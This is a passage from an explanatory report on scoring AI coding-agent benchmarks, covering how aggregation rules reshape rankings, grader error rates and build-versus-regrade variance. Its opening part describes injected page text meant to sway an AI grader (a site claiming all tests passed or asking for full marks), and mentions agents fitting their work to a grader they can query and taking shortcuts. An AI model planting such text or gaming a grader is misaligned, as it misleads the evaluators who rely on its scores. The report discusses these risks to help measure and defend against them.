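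There is even less evidence on whether text on a page can sway a grader. A broken booking site might display "All booking tests passed", or contain an instruction to give it full marks. Research on such injected instructions mostly concerns agents that carry out tasks for a user. *Render Before Reading* (2026), for instance, tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. It covers ten models and tasks that include banking and office work. The paper also tests attacks designed for images, which a grader that sees only screenshots could face too.

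An evaluator can measure a grader's risk by adding such a sentence to some of the broken copies from the seeded-defect check. If the grader accepts copies with the sentence more often than copies without it, the sentence is influencing its verdicts. A script that looks for the booking in the database isn't affected by the sentence, so it makes a useful second check.

Even an honest coding agent may fit its work to a grader it can consult repeatedly, as the agents that built unused table libraries did with their tests. The evaluator can let the agent use one set of workflows while it builds and keep another set for the final score. Using a different model as the final grader may also help, because an agent that has learned to satisfy one grader won't necessarily satisfy another.

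## Turning many verdicts into one score

A grader may issue dozens of verdicts on a single guesthouse site, and a benchmark with 50 sites produces thousands. The evaluator needs a rule for combining them into one score, and the choice of rule can change which agent ranks first, even if every verdict is correct.

### Five rules, one set of verdicts

Suppose agents A and B each build booking sites for the same four guesthouses. A grader runs ten workflows on every site, including booking a room. Each of agent A's sites passes nine workflows. Two of the sites fail the booking, and the other two fail a minor workflow, such as opening a map. Three of agent B's sites pass all ten workflows, and the fourth passes only four, including the booking.

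| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: the share of workflows that pass | 90% | 85% |
| Weighted mean: the booking counts three times | 83% | 88% |
| Threshold: the share of sites that pass at least nine workflows | 100% | 75% |
| Product: each site's share of passed workflows, times 1 if the booking works and 0 if it doesn't | 45% | 85% |
| All-or-nothing: the share of sites that pass every workflow | 0% | 75% |

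Agent A's score can range from 0% to 100% depending on how the same verdicts are combined. Under the weighted mean, agent B leads when the booking workflow has more than twice the weight of any other.

A developer who plans to repair the sites might prefer agent A, because its sites have four faults in total and agent B's have six. A guesthouse owner who can't repair anything should prefer agent B, because all of its sites take bookings and half of agent A's don't. The threshold is especially misleading for this owner because booking sites that can't take a booking still get full marks under it.

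Even a plain mean requires choosing whether to average over applications or workflows. Vibe Code Bench scores each application and then averages those scores. Its applications have between 6 and 23 workflows each, so a workflow in the smallest counts nearly four times as much as one in the largest. Pooling all the workflows would count each one equally but give the largest applications the most weight.

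### When one quality can't make up for another

Multiplying scores suits cases where success on one measure is worthless without success on another. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does this to evaluate refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what the program does. It uses 100 large refactorings that human developers made in open-source projects. For each, it runs the project's tests to check that the program still works, and it searches the code for the old patterns the developer removed and the new ones they introduced. The alignment score multiplies a correctness gate by how closely the agent followed the intended change.

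Thillen and colleagues multiply the test score by the rule score instead of averaging them, because with an average, an agent that changes nothing would score 50%. Such an agent breaks no tests, but it satisfies none of the rules, since they kept only rules that distinguish the code before the human refactoring from the code after it. With multiplication it scores zero, as does an agent that replaces every old pattern but breaks the program.

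When scores are multiplied, readers can't tell why the result is low. An average of 50% could come from an agent that breaks half of the projects and refactors the rest perfectly, or from one that breaks nothing and follows half of the rules every time. The product of several graded scores also falls quickly. A site that scores 80% on each of three qualities gets 51%, which looks poor to anyone used to averages. Publishing the separate factors too therefore helps.

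In *CODETASTE*, the best agents scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, which averaged 1,921 characters. When the prompt only named an area to improve, in 38 characters on average, agents that went straight to work scored below 8%. The score measures agreement with one developer's choice, so some of the refactorings that scored poorly might have been just as sensible. But Thillen and colleagues also saw agents take shortcuts and make changes that were too small, so equally sensible choices probably don't explain the whole gap.

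### Why ten steps can be easier than nine

Under Vibe Code Bench's former 90% threshold, a workflow with ten substeps could pass with one failure (9/10 is 90%), but a workflow with nine substeps could not (8/9 is about 89%).

This makes some longer workflows easier to pass. If each substep independently has a 95% chance of passing, the results are:

| Substeps | Failures allowed | Chance that the workflow passes |
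|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 19 | 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% |

Splitting "log in and open the calendar" into two substeps could raise a site's chance of passing by 28 percentage points without changing what the workflow tests.

Tran and colleagues chose the threshold to tolerate minor errors while requiring a workflow to be nearly complete. They score each workflow separately so that successes elsewhere in the application can't make up for a broken core step. Within a workflow, though, all substeps count equally. If the tenth substep checks that a booking is still there after a reload, a site that loses every booking on reload can still pass.

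Vals AI removed the threshold in November, so a pass now means the feature fully works. It attributes the fall in scores to this stricter rule, but it also changed the grader and the tests in the same release. The new review of failures can only raise scores, so the stricter rule alone may have lowered them by more than the published fall. The review matters more under the new rule, because one false fail is now enough to fail a workflow.

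### ViBench: the whole product has to work

Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it to an agent, applies the all-or-nothing rule to whole applications. In the original *ViBench*, which Replit developed with the investment firm Georgian, Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of tasks fully right on the first try and GPT-5.2 got 42%. The tasks included building new applications and adding to existing ones. Seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code than when extending a sound reference version.

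Scores rose quickly after that study. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 87.8% on the live leaderboard by May 2026. Some of the rise may come from a change in tasks, because the leaderboard covers 24 applications built from scratch, while the original study used 15 applications and included extensions.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a harder version from November 2026. Agents build 17 web products modelled on widely used software, adding features to each through a series of requests, 241 in total. When a product is finished, a browser agent runs its test plans, of which there are 544 in total, or 32 per product on average. A build passes only if all its plans pass.

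The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model, which anyone can download, delivered a fully working product. If the plans passed or failed independently, a 98% pass rate would produce only about 52% complete products (0.98³²). The higher figure of 65% suggests that failures cluster in some of the builds. Even so, if the 98% and the 65% belong to the same model, its incomplete products failed fewer than two plans on average, so many were probably close to working.

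The rule can also make progress look faster. Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds that passed rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Catasta has made public. With 32 independent plans per product, an increase from about 90% to 98% in the share of plans passed would be enough to produce this rise. The share of builds that pass matters more to a customer who needs a working product, but its rise doesn't mean that the models became nearly 18 times as good at writing features.

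An all-or-nothing score can distinguish models that are close to perfect. Two models that pass 98% and 99% of plans differ by one point on the mean, but by about 20 points in complete products if failures are independent. The score is much less informative when no model is close to finishing. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Lv, 2026) evaluated 11 combinations of model and harness on 43 tasks from mature company codebases. Most scored between 52.1 and 78.1, but the best, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed only six tasks (14.0%). With so few complete tasks, partial scores are more useful for telling whether a change to an agent helped. When Lv's team improved a harness and kept the model and tasks the same, the mean rose from 59.4 to 63.0.

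All-or-nothing scores also need more builds for a precise estimate, because each build contributes only a yes or a no. If a model's true pass rate is 65%, one build of each of 17 products gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Some benchmarks avoid relying on a single verdict or a test pass rate alone. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that a single verdict on a whole task misses how much of it works, while a test pass rate can overstate it. They have agents build software libraries from a separate specification for each feature, organized by how the features depend on each other. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks on the same principle as ProgramBench, reports the share of tasks that pass every test, the share that almost do, and the mean score. Readers can then see whether a model that completed few programs usually came close.

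### Small grading errors become large ones

Requiring every plan to pass also means requiring the grader to get every plan right. Suppose a product is perfect but the grader wrongly fails some of its 32 plans. If these errors are independent, the product's prospects are:

| False fails per plan | Average share of plans passed | Chance that the whole product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% |
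| 1% | 99% | 72% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |

A false-fail rate of 1% lowers a perfect product's expected score by one point under the mean and by 28 points under all-or-nothing scoring. In a benchmark with this error rate and no false passes, a model with an all-or-nothing score of 65% would have delivered complete products about 90% of the time (0.65 / 0.725).

The independence assumption matters because a grader that misreads a login page may fail every plan for that product, which concentrates the errors on fewer products. With 32 plans and a 1% false-fail rate per plan, a perfect product could pass all its plans anywhere from 68% to 99% of the time, depending on how the errors are spread. The rate reaches 99% when the grader fails all 32 plans on one product in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the others.

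Catasta writes that the grading protocol was validated to keep the strict score reliable. That reliability requires greater accuracy than most graders of this kind have reached. Even the original *ViBench* grader's 99% agreement with experts on single steps might not be enough. If half of its mismatches were false fails and each plan had five steps, a perfect product with 32 plans would have 160 chances to fail wrongly. With independent errors, it would pass every step only about 45% of the time (0.995¹⁶⁰).

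A strict rule usually catches badly broken products, even if a lenient grader gives some false passes. If the grader misses 20% of broken plans, it misses a product's only broken plan 20% of the time, but misses all three in a product with three less than 1% of the time (0.2³). The rule is much weaker on products with a single fault, which the strongest models may often build.

### What grading again can and can't correct

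Grading the same product several times helps if the errors are random. Suppose a grader randomly fails 1% of working plans. Taking the majority vote of three separate gradings would reduce the error rate to about 0.03%, and a perfect product would then pass all 32 of its plans 99% of the time instead of 72%.

But many errors repeat from one grading to the next. A browser agent that can't operate a certain date picker will probably fail the booking plan in all three gradings. If half of the 1% error rate came from repeated errors, a perfect product would pass only about 85% of the time even after the vote. In the DiagEval experiments described earlier, two plain reruns corrected only 28.1% of the false fails on one benchmark, so repeated errors can make up most of the total. A vote also can't correct a test plan that includes a requirement the customer never requested.

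Rerunning only the failures and accepting any plan that passes once removes random false fails, but it also gives broken software more chances to pass. If a grader accepts a broken feature 20% of the time, it will accept it at least once in three independent attempts 49% of the time. The guesthouse's booking form may also itself work on some attempts and fail on others, in which case the failures matter to guests too.

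Repeated grading also can't show whether the agent was lucky with the particular application it built. Tran and colleagues measured this separately, using six tasks and three models. First, each model built every task five times, and the grader tested each of the 90 applications once. Then they took one application per model and task and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade it five times. The table gives the average scores with their standard errors, in percent:

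| Model | New builds, each graded once | Same builds, graded five times | Share of variance attributed to building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4 ± 3.5 | 37.6 ± 1.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6 ± 4.0 | 51.3 ± 1.2 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7 ± 5.0 | 45.7 ± 3.0 | 73.5 |

Most of the variation in scores came from differences between builds. The published shares slightly overstate this, because the new builds' scores also include the grader's random variation. Subtracting that variation gives about 92%, 91% and 64%, so roughly a third of the variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have come from the grader.

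Gemini 3.1 Pro's six regraded applications averaged 37.6%, with a standard error of only one point, but its average over 30 builds was 19.4%. Regrading the same six applications more times, without new builds, would have reduced the standard error but left the score almost twice as high as the model's 30-build average.

Lv likewise found that results on individual tasks varied less between repeated gradings than between repeated runs of the agent. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend more of it on new builds than on regrading old ones, unless the grader is as variable as LiveEvalBench's.

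Running more builds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 tasks. In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.2 points on Vibe Code Bench, but each score had a standard error of more than four points. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, but Tran and colleagues advise caution about near ties.

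### Similar names and very different scores

Even a precise score applies only to the benchmark that produced it. The Chinese company MiniMax has a series of benchmarks called VIBE, which is unrelated to both ViBench and Vibe Code Bench. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives results on one of them, VIBE-Pro, for four models that Tran and colleagues also tested:

| Model | Vibe Code Bench, March 2026 | VIBE-Pro |
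|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9 | 54.2 |

MiniMax M2.5 nearly matches the two Claude models on VIBE-Pro and beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13 points, but it scores less than half as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro on Vibe Code Bench. VIBE-Pro can't simply be easier, because the other three models' scores differ by at most nine points between the two benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores slightly lower on VIBE-Pro.

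Vibe Code Bench and MiniMax's VIBE benchmarks differ in their tasks and scoring. Vibe Code Bench covers only web applications, requires certain technologies and doesn't score appearance. MiniMax's *Why We Built VIBE Bench* (2026) describes the original VIBE as covering websites, scientific simulations, Android and iOS apps, and backend services. It checks whether an application runs, works correctly and looks professional. For VIBE-Pro, MiniMax uses Claude Code to test interactions and visual effects, and averages three runs. A model that makes attractive simulations but struggles with user accounts could do well on MiniMax's benchmark and badly on Vibe Code Bench.

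Other differences may also have contributed, such as MiniMax M2.5's lack of vision on Vibe Code Bench. Payments and email explain little of its low score, since it scored only 18.7% on the tasks that needed neither. MiniMax developed both the model and VIBE-Pro, and it promotes VIBE as a standard for training models as well as evaluating them, so its models may have had more practice with similar tasks. VIBE-Pro is an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't easily measure how much each factor matters.

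Scores from different versions of VIBE aren't comparable either. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists MiniMax M2.1 at 88.6% on the original version in its *VIBE Leaderboard*. M2.5 then scored 54.2% on VIBE-Pro, and LLM Stats lists the later M3 at 50.1% on VIBE-V2. The falling scores don't show that MiniMax's models got worse, because each score comes from a different version and MiniMax deliberately made VIBE-Pro harder than the original.

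### What a published score has to state

A score such as "78% on web applications" could describe almost any of the results above. To interpret it, a reader needs to know:

- **The version:** the exact benchmark, its date, and the version of the grader. Vals AI's change in November lowered scores for applications that hadn't changed at all.
- **The unit:** whether the percentage counts substeps, workflows or complete applications, and whether each application has equal weight.
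- **The rule:** any weights, thresholds or gates, and which parts a product multiplies.
- **The failures:** what happens to projects that don't start and to gradings that break off. A score that leaves out invalid runs needs the number of runs left out.
- **The agent:** the model, its harness, its time limit, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of tasks and of new builds per task, with a standard error that doesn't come only from regrading the same builds.
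- **The grader's errors:** false fails and false passes separately, measured at the level that the score counts. Agreement on single steps isn't enough for a score that counts complete products.
- **The benchmark's owner:** whether the developer of a tested model also made the tasks, and whether other people can run them.

Publishing the individual verdicts would be even better, because readers could apply whichever rule suits their purpose. Evaluators should also keep the finished applications so they can regrade them when the grader changes.
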